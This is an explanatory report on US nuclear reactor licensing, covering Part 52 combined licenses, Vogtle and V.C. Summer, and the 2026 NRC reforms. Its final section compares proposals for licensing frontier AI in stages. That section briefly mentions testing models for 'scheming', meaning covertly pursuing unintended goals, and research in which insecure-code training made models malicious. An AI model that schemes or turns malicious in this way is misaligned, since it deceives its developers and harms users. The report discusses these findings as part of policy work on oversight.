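Sentelle argued that the Act requires a "hearing" and a finding but does not specify how the NRC must conduct them. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which courts then followed, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Act did not forbid the NRC from relying on findings it had already made, and the Supreme Court had let other agencies do something similar. In disability cases, for example, the law gave each claimant an individual hearing, but the government could rely on a general rule about which jobs were available.

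The opponents cited a 1984 decision of the same court, under which a hearing generally had to be open to all issues of material fact. Sentelle read it more narrowly, writing that the NRC could not stop people from *ever* raising a material issue but did not have to let them raise the same issue twice. Under Part 52, they could get a hearing on every material issue "at some point in the licensing process."

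This is a good answer for anything people could have known at the earlier hearing. It is much weaker for information that did not exist yet, which was the panel's concern. If a valve first fails in 2015, nobody could have raised the failure at a hearing in 2010. The full court's answer was that people can petition the NRC about such a problem, but they have no right to a hearing on it.

Congress ended the dispute three months later with the Energy Policy Act of October 24, 1992. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the act added provisions on combined licenses to sections 185 and 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, covering applications filed after May 8, 1991. The combined license therefore no longer depended on how judges read a law written for two separate approvals.

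The standard for getting a hearing changed too. Under the 1989 rule, an opponent had to show that the plant had not met a criterion and that this was good cause to modify or prohibit operation. The present standard also covers a criterion the plant will not meet, which helps opponents who must file before the plant's tests are finished, but it requires them to identify the specific danger. Merrifield, who studied the legislative history for his 2007 vote, concluded that Congress had wanted "to severely restrict the likelihood of a hearing on ITAAC." The NRC's newer reactor rules, Part 53, use the same standard.

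### What the builder gains and pays

The company's main gain is what lawyers call finality. Section 52.98 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Finality of combined licenses; information requests*, bars the NRC from changing the license, the design or the tests after it issues the license, with limited exceptions, chiefly changes that the backfit rule allows. Design certifications have their own protection. The NRC can request information only if it is worth the burden on the company, unless it is checking compliance with existing requirements.

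Unlike TerraPower, the holder of a combined license can cite an approved design when the NRC asks for a change. The NRC can still require whatever is needed to protect the public adequately, but it no longer has the easy leverage it had over finished plants after Three Mile Island.

In exchange, the company must do most of its engineering before it has permission to build. It spends more money while the NRC may still refuse, although far less than it would lose if the NRC rejected a finished plant. Some details can be settled later. Klein's comments from November 2006 mention "design acceptance criteria" that left some design issues unresolved even in certified designs, so the NRC might have to consider them again for each plant.

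The company also gives up the freedom to change the design during construction, which builders under Part 50 have. Lochbaum pointed out that a combined license holder must get formal approval to revise something the NRC has already reviewed, and he found it funny that the industry had asked for this. Approval usually means a license amendment, which opponents can challenge and for which the NRC charged $272 an hour in 2014.

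He overstates the problem slightly. The regulations let a company make some changes outside a certified design without prior approval, generally if they add no more than minimal risk. The NRC can also put an amendment into effect before any hearing if it finds that the amendment involves no significant hazard, a power Congress gave it in 1983. But a design error found halfway through construction is more awkward to correct under Part 52, because the drawings are part of the license.

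The arrangement suits a design that engineers have worked out in detail, preferably one that several companies will build. It is a poor fit for a prototype such as Fermi 1 or Kemmerer, because engineers are still answering some of the safety questions during construction.

The NRC now wants to make these terms more favorable to companies. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would set new thresholds for changes that the agency demands in plants using certified designs, and give companies more flexibility to make their own changes. Site permits would no longer expire. Companies could also start some construction as soon as the NRC accepted an application for review. That construction would mostly be on parts that matter little to safety, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026),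 but companies would spend more on building before the safety decision, which is supposed to come first.

### The public's second chance

Lochbaum notes that under the two-step process, opponents needed to win only once to stop a reactor, while the company had to win both times. The combined license leaves opponents one broad hearing before construction and a narrow one at the end of it. Design certification may move the main safety argument even earlier, to a national rulemaking about a standard reactor. A family in Georgia, for example, had little reason to take part in that rulemaking if no company had yet proposed to build one nearby.

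Losing the second hearing looks less serious given the record of the two-step process, in which no second hearing led to a final refusal. A hearing before construction also comes when refusal costs little, so Part 52 does much of what Senator Humphrey and Justice Douglas asked for.

But the second hearing could do more than block a license. At Byron, it forced the company to reinspect doubtful work. Opponents have mainly lost the power to make a company prove its case in public once the plant is built, and to raise what has been learned in the meantime. The NRC can still act on new information by itself, so the loss matters most when the agency is slow or wrong.

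The reply to the critics therefore depends on a serious early hearing. The Act requires the NRC to hold a hearing on every combined license application, as it does for construction permits, but when nobody objects, the hearing is largely a check of the staff's work. Until 2026, section 52.97 allowed the NRC to issue a combined license only after that hearing and a report from its independent advisory committee. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) removed both conditions from the section, effective May 15, though the Act still requires the hearing. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the rule also removed detailed hearing requirements to allow for informal meetings.

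The American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026) reports that the commissioners have since delegated these uncontested hearings to the NRC's executive director for operations, who can pass them to an office director. The hearings should generally take place near the proposed site, which may bring in more local people than the written hearing for Kemmerer did. But the official in charge may now be the head of the office that reviewed the application. Contested hearings have not changed, so an opponent who is ready in time can still argue the full case before construction. If nobody is ready, the early decision that Part 52 relies on gets less independent scrutiny than it did in 1989, and the final hearing can't make up for that.

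## What happened when the combined license was used?

The NRC has issued combined licenses for 14 reactors. Companies finished two of them, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Two more, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, are unfinished, and none of the other ten has been built.

### The count

NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors* lists 20 applications as of July 2025. Companies filed 18 of them between July 2007 and June 2009. The NRC granted eight, which cover the 14 reactors. Companies withdrew eight others and suspended two, the NRC denied the one from Oklo, and it had received one only in part. (The withdrawn group includes Calvert Cliffs 3, which the NRC had turned down in 2013 over foreign ownership.)

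The dates in NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* show what became of the eight successful applications.

| Reactors | License issued | Years from application to license | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | February 2012 | 3.9 | In commercial operation since 2023 and 2024 |
| Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | March 2012 | 4.0 | Construction stopped in 2017, licenses ended in 2019 |
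| Fermi 3, Michigan | May 2015 | 6.6 | License held but not used |
| South Texas 3 and 4 | February 2016 | 8.4 | Licenses ended in 2018 |
| Levy 1 and 2, Florida | October 2016 | 8.2 | Licenses ended in 2018 |
| Lee 1 and 2, South Carolina | December 2016 | 9.0 | Licenses held but not used |
| North Anna 3, Virginia | June 2017 | 9.5 | License held but not used |
| Turkey Point 6 and 7, Florida | April 2018 | 8.8 | Licenses held but not used |

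It is unclear from the dates whether the NRC or the applicants caused the long reviews. But even the fastest review took about twice as long as the one for Kemmerer's construction permit, which is unsurprising because a combined license requires a final design.

By this count the combined license did much worse than the construction permit, because 133 of the 177 permits led to a full-power license. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can get a combined license and wait for a better time to build. The license's 40-year term starts only when the NRC finds that the finished plant has passed its tests. If a better time never comes, the company loses what it spent on the application and some engineering, far less than the owners of Zimmer or Midland lost. Companies still held licenses for six unbuilt reactors in September 2026, according to the NRC. Duke Energy holds the two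 for Lee, and Folks (2026), in *Duke Energy Makes a Big Nuclear Power Play*, expects South Carolina to figure prominently in the company's new nuclear plans.

### Vogtle's license and its 195 amendments

Vogtle's owners, led by Georgia Power, chose the AP1000, a Westinghouse design with safety systems that are supposed to shut the reactor down without operators or outside power. The NRC had certified the design in 2006, so the owners should have been able to use it as approved.

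But Westinghouse filed a major revision the next year. Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* quotes David Matthews, who had directed new reactor licensing at the NRC, on what followed: "We didn't see the challenge that would ensue." The applicants for Vogtle and Summer had to change their applications each time the certification changed. Meanwhile, the designers and their customers were collecting mistakes and construction difficulties that they would have to fix. They could put off a change until after the license if it would not alter the NRC's safety findings.

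The NRC let some site work begin in August 2009 and issued the licenses on February 10, 2012. By August 2023 it had dealt with 195 requests to amend them. In 104 of these, the company running the project, Southern Nuclear, also needed an exemption from the certified design. These figures come from the NRC's own review of the project, Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*.

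Some of the requests were minor. The certification gave one class of information special protection, and that protection covered whole documents, so Southern Nuclear needed an amendment to edit a bibliography. The license also required nitrogen for a flow test on part of the emergency cooling system. The plant's nitrogen system wasn't finished, so Southern Nuclear wanted to use compressed air. The NRC's staff thought air was acceptable, but the company still had to get an amendment and an exemption. A third requirement was to check the protective sheaths on some temperature sensors in their final position before the NRC would allow fuel loading, but workers could not install those sensors until the fuel was in the reactor.

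The average review of a license amendment rose from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016. In 2017 NRC managers set targets and made the reviews a priority, and review times fell. *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, which Roberts presented to the NRC in 2022, uses Southern Nuclear's own figures and gives a median of 184 days from submission to approval. While it waited for an amendment, the company could ask whether the NRC objected to the change and, if not, go ahead and build it. If the NRC then refused the amendment, the company had to put the plant back as it was.

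### Too many tests, written too tightly

The license for Unit 3 originally contained 875 ITAAC, the tests and criteria that the finished plant had to meet. Southern Nuclear found the paperwork for each one burdensome, so it used amendments to delete some and merge others, which left 398. But some of the merged ITAAC were so large that the company could not close them until near the end of construction, even when it had finished parts of the work years earlier.

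Fixing the criteria in advance removed some room for argument, though less than one might expect. One criterion required the coating inside the containment building to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. The NRC found a batch at 99.88. Southern Nuclear had to analyze the batch and justify its use in a report, which NRC staff then had to review. Narrowly missing the numerical limit therefore led to more of the engineering judgment that the limit was meant to replace. Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend allowing a range of values or using fewer numerical criteria.

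Ambiguous wording also caused trouble. Several entries called for tests at "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but the license never gave values for these. One reading would have required workers to open large valves in a way that emptied part of the reactor's cooling system into the containment building. For another entry, Southern Nuclear thought it had to check that the barriers controlling entry to the plant were in the right places, while the NRC thought the company also had to show that they worked. The disagreement surfaced only when inspectors came to check, and the company did the extra testing.

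### Six hundred cables

A nuclear plant has duplicate safety systems, and builders separate the cables of these systems from each other and from ordinary cables so that a single fault can't disable them all. In 1975, a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant disabled several safety systems at once.

In November 2020 Southern Nuclear began walking through Unit 3 to check its cables. There turned out to be about 600 places, in 22 systems, where safety cables ran too close to others, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021). Some of the trays and conduits holding the cables also did not meet earthquake requirements. Quality control inspectors had missed faults in at least 26 completed packages of work. At other times they had noticed a fault and told the workers to fix it, but had not recorded it because the job was still in progress, so nobody could see the pattern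 of faults.

In April 2021 the NRC's own inspectors found a second group of faults, in 16 electrical cabinets that help shut down the reactor and its coolant pumps. Southern Nuclear argued that the faults posed very little risk. The NRC's standard scoring suggested the risk might be substantial, but the staff thought the score was too high because the cables would fail only if a neighboring cable failed first. The staff rated both findings "white", meaning low to moderate safety significance.

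The public was in no added danger because the reactor had no fuel in it. But NRC noted that the plant could not have operated within the regulations if Southern Nuclear had left the cable trays as they were. The company had to do extensive rework. Even so, inspectors found cables too close together at four more valves on June 21, 2022, according to NRC records.

Altman and colleagues had described similar failures at plants built in the 1970s and 1980s, and the combined license did not prevent them from happening again. It did require the plant to meet criteria for cable separation before loading fuel, which gave the NRC a firm reason to insist on repairs. But Southern Nuclear and the NRC discovered the faults by inspecting the plant during construction. The pumps and switches would probably have passed a final test of whether they worked, since a misplaced cable works normally until something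 nearby catches fire.

### Permission to load fuel, and the bill

Southern Nuclear told the NRC on July 29, 2022 that it had completed every test for Unit 3. On August 3 the NRC made its first finding that a plant met all the criteria, which allowed the company to load fuel. The NRC made the second such finding for Unit 4 on July 28, 2023, after the company gave notice on July 20.

Seabrook 1 waited almost four years between completion and its full-power license, so a wait of about a week is a real success for Part 52. The one-week figure makes the process look somewhat better than it was, because Nist and Lopez-Santiago count a plant as complete only when its owner reports that every test is done. Time spent arguing about a test, or rewiring a room to pass one, therefore counts as construction and not as part of the wait.

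Unit 3 took almost another year to enter service. After loading fuel, the operators found leaks and vibrating pipes. The license's operating limits assumed that the core had already run at full power. Under those limits, the operators would have had to return the plant to an earlier stage of startup to make repairs, even though the unused fuel was much less dangerous. The NRC granted urgent amendments in early 2023 and later approved less strict startup limits for Unit 4. Work on one pipe brace needed amendment number 189, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3*. The Institute, which favors nuclear power, attributed most of the cost of that delay to interest on the billions already invested.

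Construction of Unit 4 went better than that of Unit 3. Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* reports that hot functional testing, in which operators heat the plant to working conditions before loading fuel, took 94 days at Unit 3 and 42 at Unit 4. According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* (2024), its inspectors spent about 34,400 hours directly inspecting Unit 3 and 19,100 on Unit 4.

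The owners originally expected the two Vogtle reactors to cost $14 billion and to start in 2016 and 2017. The reactors started in July 2023 and April 2024, and Georgia Power's estimate of the total cost had risen above $30 billion, according to EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). The Associated Press calculated that the project cost the owners $31 billion, as WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* reports. Westinghouse, the original contractor, also paid the owners $3.7 billion to leave the project, which brings the total close to $35 billion. S&P Global (2024) cautions that the total is hard to determine because several owners financed their own shares.

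### V.C. Summer

The Summer reactors had the same design and main contractor as Vogtle, and the same kind of license, issued seven weeks later. After Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, Vogtle's owners continued without it, but South Carolina Electric & Gas stopped work at Summer on July 31, 2017, and most of the workers left. The company asked the NRC to withdraw the licenses that December, and the NRC ended them in March 2019.

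Someone may yet finish the reactors. By May 2026 the investment company Brookfield had chosen The Nuclear Company, a developer whose team had worked at Vogtle, for a new joint venture that would assess the project and oversee it if the investors decide to go ahead. According to the companies' announcement, reprinted in Новая общественная газета's *Brookfield и The Nuclear Company объединились для создания новой компании*, the project depends on further assessment, regulatory approvals and final contracts. Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility, supports the plan. The NRC ended the original licenses seven years ago, so they can't help much, and any new builder will have to show how years of standing idle have affected the concrete and steel.

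The Summer project also shows that the first approval may not be enough to get a plant finished. The owners had settled nearly every safety question with the NRC, but they abandoned the half-built plant because it had become too expensive.

### Was it the licensing?

Tim Echols, then a member of the Georgia commission that sets the utility's prices, listed the project's difficulties for other regulators in *Vogtle 3 & 4 Challenges Faced & Overcome* (2024). He mentions licensing once, to say that the 2011 Fukushima accident delayed the license by ten months or more. The other difficulties are a workforce that had not built a reactor for 30 years, trouble with suppliers and prefabricated modules, the loss of the fixed-price contract when Westinghouse went bankrupt, competition for skilled workers, and the COVID-19 pandemic.

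Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC caused no unnecessary delay. They point out that the staff usually approved an amendment by the date Southern Nuclear had requested. This is the agency marking its own work, and the company presumably chose those dates knowing how long a review took. But the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, partly agreed. Its director for new plant licensing, Russ Bell, told Reuters Events that the biggest problems so far had "little or nothing to do" with Part 52. (He had a reason to defend the rule as well, since he credited it with there being any US plants under construction at all.)

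Vogtle and Summer were under the same rules, so the rules can't explain why Vogtle was finished and Summer was abandoned. Vogtle's Unit 4 was under the same rules as Unit 3 but finished its main test in less than half the time, which suggests that the builders were learning.

However, the license made it more expensive to complete an unfinished design. A builder under Part 50 could have moved many of the same pipes and told the NRC later. At Vogtle, Southern Nuclear often needed an engineer to write a request, a lawyer to check it and the NRC to review it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many days these requests added, so it is hard to say more than that licensing was probably a minor cause of the delay and a real nuisance.

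The supply chain seems to have mattered more. Early in both projects, most NRC inspections took place at the suppliers' factories, and some suppliers of safety equipment did not fully understand their duty to help workers report concerns. When Vogtle changed its main contractor, the NRC had to inspect the quality assurance program again. Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office, listed several lessons from Vogtle for Reuters Events, the first being to complete the design before construction began.

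The NRC's 1989 rule was supposed to ensure that a reactor's design was finished before construction began. But design certification covered only the detail the regulator needed to judge safety, which is less than a builder needs to build the plant. So Vogtle still had many of the problems of "design-as-you-go" construction, even though its design had been approved.

### Back to two steps

Most developers of new reactor designs have gone back to Part 50. Five have applied for construction permits in the current round of projects, according to TradingPedia's *Blue Energy Submits Part 1 NRC Filing for Texas Project* (2026).

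TerraPower received its construction permit for Kemmerer first, in March 2026. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, then received one for a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River (T&D World, *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*). X-energy and the chemical company Dow received theirs on November 9, for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow plant in Texas (Port Lavaca Wave, *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*). Holtec has applied in stages for two reactors in Michigan (The Western Journal, *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer*).

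| Project | Position in November 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | Permit issued in March | The final design, including the sodium-salt heat exchangers |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (TVA) | Permit issued | TVA had announced no construction date |
| Long Mott, Texas (X-energy and Dow) | Permit issued in November | The final design, and Dow's decision whether to build |
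| Palisades, Michigan (Holtec) | First part of the application under review | The permit |
| Port of Victoria, Texas (Blue Energy) | First part of the application filed in September | The second part, due in late 2027, and the decision to invest |

Two-step licensing suits X-energy because the company can finalize its design after it gets a construction permit. It also plans to use that time to line up suppliers and prepare its operating license application. A combined license would have required a final design first, and X-energy would then have needed the NRC's approval for many of the changes its suppliers and builders asked for, as Southern Nuclear did.

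The permit also comes before Dow decides whether to build. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and says it will assess whether the project is competitive and affordable before deciding to build. A permit on these terms is a fairly cheap way to find out whether the regulator will object to the site or the general type of reactor. Justice Douglas's worry about momentum does not apply until someone starts spending on construction.

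Blue Energy has gone further by proposing to build a gas-fired power plant first, along with equipment that the reactors will later share. In its first filing, the company asks the NRC to approve that order of work and to let it start deep foundations and shafts for one reactor. If the NRC refused the reactors, Blue Energy would still own a gas plant that it could run, a fallback that TerraPower lacks.

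In return, these companies accept the risk that the NRC might reject a finished plant, a risk the industry complained about to Congress in 1954. They seem to consider this less of a threat than freezing a new design too early. The NRC has never issued a final refusal for a finished commercial reactor, so this is a reasonable bet for them. It is less comfortable for the public, because the bet depends partly on the NRC finding it hard to refuse a finished plant.

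The choice between the two systems therefore depends largely on how settled the design is. If the regulator approves a design in advance, it also has to approve each later change, which happened 195 times at Vogtle. Two-step licensing lets the builder change the design freely, but the regulator has to judge the result after the money has been spent.

A single approval makes the most sense for a design that has already been built. The AP1000 now has been, and in October 2026 the NRC renewed its certification through 2066, incorporating lessons from Vogtle. Fermi America applied for a combined license for four AP1000s in 2025, and Patel (2026) reports plans for up to six more in *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*.

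### The rules of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC has since issued or proposed several sets of rules.

Part 53, which the NRC made final in March 2026, is a third way to license a reactor. Parts 50 and 52 were developed around water-cooled reactors and were an awkward fit for Kemmerer. Part 53 is meant for any type of reactor and relies more on estimates of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. It offers both one-step and two-step licensing, so it does not settle the argument over which is better.

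The second set is the proposed rewrite of Parts 50 and 52, published on July 1. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page document containing 17 reforms. Several respond to Vogtle. One would let a company that meets set criteria depart from some of the most protected parts of a certified design without an exemption, because the NRC now thinks some of the changes at Vogtle "may not have been important to safety".

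Under the proposal, the NRC could also no longer order changes to a certified design just to make plants more alike. This gives builders more certainty, but standard plants were one of the main aims of Part 52 in 1989. If owners have more freedom to make changes and the NRC has less power to correct them, the tenth plant of a design may differ noticeably from the first. Standardization remains a stated goal of the proposal.

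The NRC would also change how it defines the accidents a designer must plan for, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". That is sensible if engineers know which risks are realistic. The blocked fuel at Fermi 1 and the stuck valve at Three Mile Island suggest that they sometimes don't, particularly with a new type of reactor.

The executive order also asked for a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had already tested, and in October the NRC followed with a rule on reusing data from federal demonstrations. Harvey Brooks, who advised the AEC on Fermi 1, would probably have approved of the principle, because he wanted someone to build and run a prototype before a commercial plant. The data are more useful the more closely the commercial reactor resembles the one the government tested. A larger core or a different supplier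 could make an old result misleading.

### Speed, staff and independence

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh argues that the old rules "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". He calls exemptions inefficient and unpredictable, and wants developers to have a choice of licensing routes. When the NRC issued X-energy's permit, he said the agency had kept to an 18-month schedule and shown that a review could be both rigorous and predictable. He hopes the commissioners will take up the final version of the July rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

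There is a good case for speed, because interest on a late plant is expensive and some of the work at Vogtle had almost no safety value. A quick decision can also be careful. The staff made the fuel-loading findings in about a week because they had reviewed most of the documents beforehand.

The same executive order told the NRC to reorganize and cut staff, although it allowed the offices that license new reactors to grow. Critics fear that experienced people are leaving just as applications arrive. Vogtle partly supports this concern, because the NRC's speed there depended on having plenty of people. The agency set up an office for the project, trained extra reviewers for a rush of test results that never came, and had staff ready to work evenings and weekends. After 2017, Vogtle was also the only nuclear plant under construction in the country, and Nist and Lopez-Santiago warn that priorities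 will be harder to set when companies are building several different designs at once. Nieh himself accepts that the reforms will depend on the skills of the staff.

Critics also fear that the NRC's commissioners will hesitate to refuse a project that the White House wants. Trump dismissed one of the five, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, before his term had ended. The concern is more serious because the NRC has also loosened its rules on mandatory hearings and advisory committee reports.

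So far there is little evidence either way. The NRC has issued construction permits quickly, but they leave most of the difficult questions for later, and a hurried permit can do only limited harm if the second review is strict. In 1961 Justice Brennan trusted the AEC's commissioners to refuse an unsafe plant regardless of the money already spent. TerraPower will probably apply for its operating license before the end of the decade, and the NRC will then have to judge a nearly finished reactor that the federal government helped pay for.

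## Who has proposed approving AI in stages, and what does the law now require?

A company in the European Union, the United States or China can train an AI model without government permission. China comes closest to requiring a release license, because a company there must complete a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. European and Californian laws require the developers of the largest models to report on their work, but do not require them to get government approval.

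Researchers have proposed stricter systems since at least 2023. Most would require one approval before training and another before release, similar to the NRC's two-step licensing of reactors, although several researchers drew more on aviation and medicine than on nuclear power.

### The proposed gates

The most detailed plan for approving AI in stages is Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. Anderljung and colleagues have also proposed a plan, as have Mark and Scher, and Haydn Belfield in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Stix and colleagues address the period when only the developer uses the model.

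| Plan | Before training | Before use or release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Possibly a license, for developers with good security and a risk assessment | A license, for developers that meet safety standards | A government regulator |
| Salvador | Authorization, based on the training plan, expected abilities and security | Approval, if experiments show that the model meets a list of requirements | A government regulator |
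| Belfield | Notice, later a risk assessment, eventually approval | Shared test results, eventually approval | Regulators, with independent assessors |
| Mark and Scher | A safety case for release | Approval to publish the weights or offer access | An agency that Congress empowers |
| Stix and colleagues | Nothing | Permission for staff to use the model, based on tests | An oversight board, possibly with outside members |

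In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of the time could burden developers more than the risks justified. They wanted governments to prepare for models that could do large-scale harm, and they treated a license to release a model as the main safeguard. To get one, a developer would have to test the model for dangerous abilities and for whether it reliably did what people intended, and let outside experts examine it. The developer would keep the license only while it continued to comply.

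They argued for a license before training partly because a model could be stolen. Developers also let staff and paid testers use a model well before release, and might never release it, instead using it to produce things to sell. The conditions they suggested were modest. The developer would protect the model from theft, assess the risks before the run and keep a register of incidents. A regulator could check these without deciding whether the finished model would be safe to release. The NRC's finding before construction goes further because it also covers the reactor's operation.

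Salvador's system would cover any model whose training needs more than a set amount of computation. To apply for authorization, the developer would submit details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how its abilities would grow, and would show that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. If the finished model met the requirements, the regulator would issue a card setting out how the developer could deploy it and what safety work had to continue.

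Salvador's regulator would write that list partway through development, when it knew something about how the model was turning out but the developer did not yet have a finished product to defend. This timing falls between the NRC's two systems, since Part 52 fixes a list of tests before construction and Part 50 has no list that settles the operating license.

Salvador credits the FAA's process with keeping deaths in American commercial aviation to only two between 2010 and his 2024 report. That count excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft without fully understanding the flight control software that contributed to both crashes.

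Belfield would phase in similar approval requirements. Developers would at first notify the government of a large training run, in later years submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. Requirements for release would be phased in the same way, and a regulator that was not satisfied could make the developer run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further. To catch secret training runs, auditors would receive anonymous usage reports from the largest data centers and might later inspect the centers. Governments could deny advanced chips to a company that stayed outside the system.

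His plan assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power for training. He accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. A threshold based on the size of the training run could also miss the growing share of gains that comes from post-training.

Mark and Scher would ask for a safety case for release before development starts. This is closer to a combined reactor license than to a construction permit, because the developer would have to defend the finished model before it existed. They draw on the NRC mainly for the idea of building in protection against accidents. For AI, they suggest keeping a model's computers off outside networks and preventing its weights from leaving.

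Stix and colleagues looked at how the US regulates dangerous products before they are sold. Reactors built only for research and testing need a construction permit and an operating license, just as commercial ones do, so a company can't avoid NRC licensing by keeping a reactor for its own use. This is the nearest nuclear parallel to deploying AI internally, but they put it in an appendix because the effects of a reactor accident are usually more local than those of a toxic chemical in the air or water. They gave more weight to the rules on dangerous pathogens, which a laboratory may not possess until it registers with the government, and on new pesticides, which a manufacturer needs a permit to test.

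Their own recommendations are milder than these examples because they address companies rather than lawmakers. They want an oversight board to decide which staff may use a new model and for what. Qualified experts would first test the model for "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The board might consist of outsiders, and in high-stakes cases a government agency could have a veto, without which the company would in effect be licensing itself.

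### The case against licensing

A license can protect the companies that already have one, because large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams that newcomers can't. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and warned that a regulator with too little expertise could fall under the industry's influence. Their group included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would worry a skeptic. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had overseen.

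Belfield answers that a high threshold would affect only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, each able to manage a frontier training run only once or twice a year. Compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. This is a good answer as long as the threshold keeps rising. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will gradually cover universities and start-ups.

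Opponents can also argue that nobody knows how to test these models well enough. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that testing methods were at an early stage and relied largely on custom-made tests, and they wanted future tests to depend less on the evaluator's judgment. Two of the five main difficulties Salvador lists are writing a complete set of requirements and finding experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. A government that acted too soon could write poor tests into law that are hard to remove. Supporters sensibly reply that governments should invest in better tests now and update the rules regularly, but this is also an argument for waiting.

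Weak tests would also make an agency's decisions harder to defend in court. Judges strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Mark and Scher explain that an AI agency would have to support its criteria with evidence, apply them consistently and give a reasonable basis for failing a model. The NRC can use a standard as loose as "reasonable assurance" partly because it can cite decades of experience with similar reactors, while a new agency refusing a new kind of model would have much less to cite.

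### Would an AI license restrict speech?

An AI developer could argue that a licensing law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, an argument nobody made about the Fermi 1 reactor. Some precedent exists for applying the amendment to software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a US rule that required a license to export encryption software, which kept him from freely publishing his own program. Lower courts sided with him because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. The appeals court did not extend that reasoning to object code, the version that only a machine uses.

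Mark and Scher use this distinction to predict how courts would treat AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them. It probably doesn't cover model weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine, trillions of them in the largest models. Text that a person produces with a model is probably protected, because the model is a tool for that person's speech and others have a right to receive it. These questions are unsettled, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on any of them.

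If a court treated releasing a model as speech, a license requirement would be a prior restraint, meaning the government blocks speech before it happens. Courts almost never allow a direct ban on publication. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the test was whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Licensing systems are held to a less strict test, but they need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review. The government also has the burden of justifying any refusal.

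That last condition would be a major change from reactor licensing. At Byron, the company lost because it had the burden of proof. An AI agency would instead have to justify refusing a model, which is much harder if the tests are unreliable. Mark and Scher also say that developers should have to demonstrate safety before approval, but they do not explain how the two burdens would fit together. Kemmerer's 23-month review would probably not count as prompt.

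An agency could avoid some of these conditions if its tests ignored the content of speech. A test of whether a model breaks into computers might qualify, because it concerns conduct. The government would then need to show only that the rule was substantially related to an important interest. But a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon depends on the content of the model's answers. Courts uphold a rule like that only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

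Mark and Scher think this one could. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on aid to designated terrorist groups, including training in how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. By analogy, it could restrict a model because of harm that had not happened yet. They are more confident about biological weapons than about people losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

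A good objection is that required safety training might change what a model says on other subjects. Mark and Scher cite research showing that training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious in unrelated conversations, and other work suggesting that safety training can worsen political bias. They answer that the aim is to prevent harmful conduct, and that a better understanding of models would probably reduce the side effects. A court may accept the first point, but the second is a hope about future research. They also contrast safety testing with the censorship in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square protests. Opponents of licensing could use the same example to show what a government might do once it controls which models reach the public.

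### What Congress would have to do

No US agency has the power to license frontier models. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it regulates something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its general authority over power plant emissions to shift electricity generation from coal to other sources. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI approval. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in 2023, but Congress has not enacted one.

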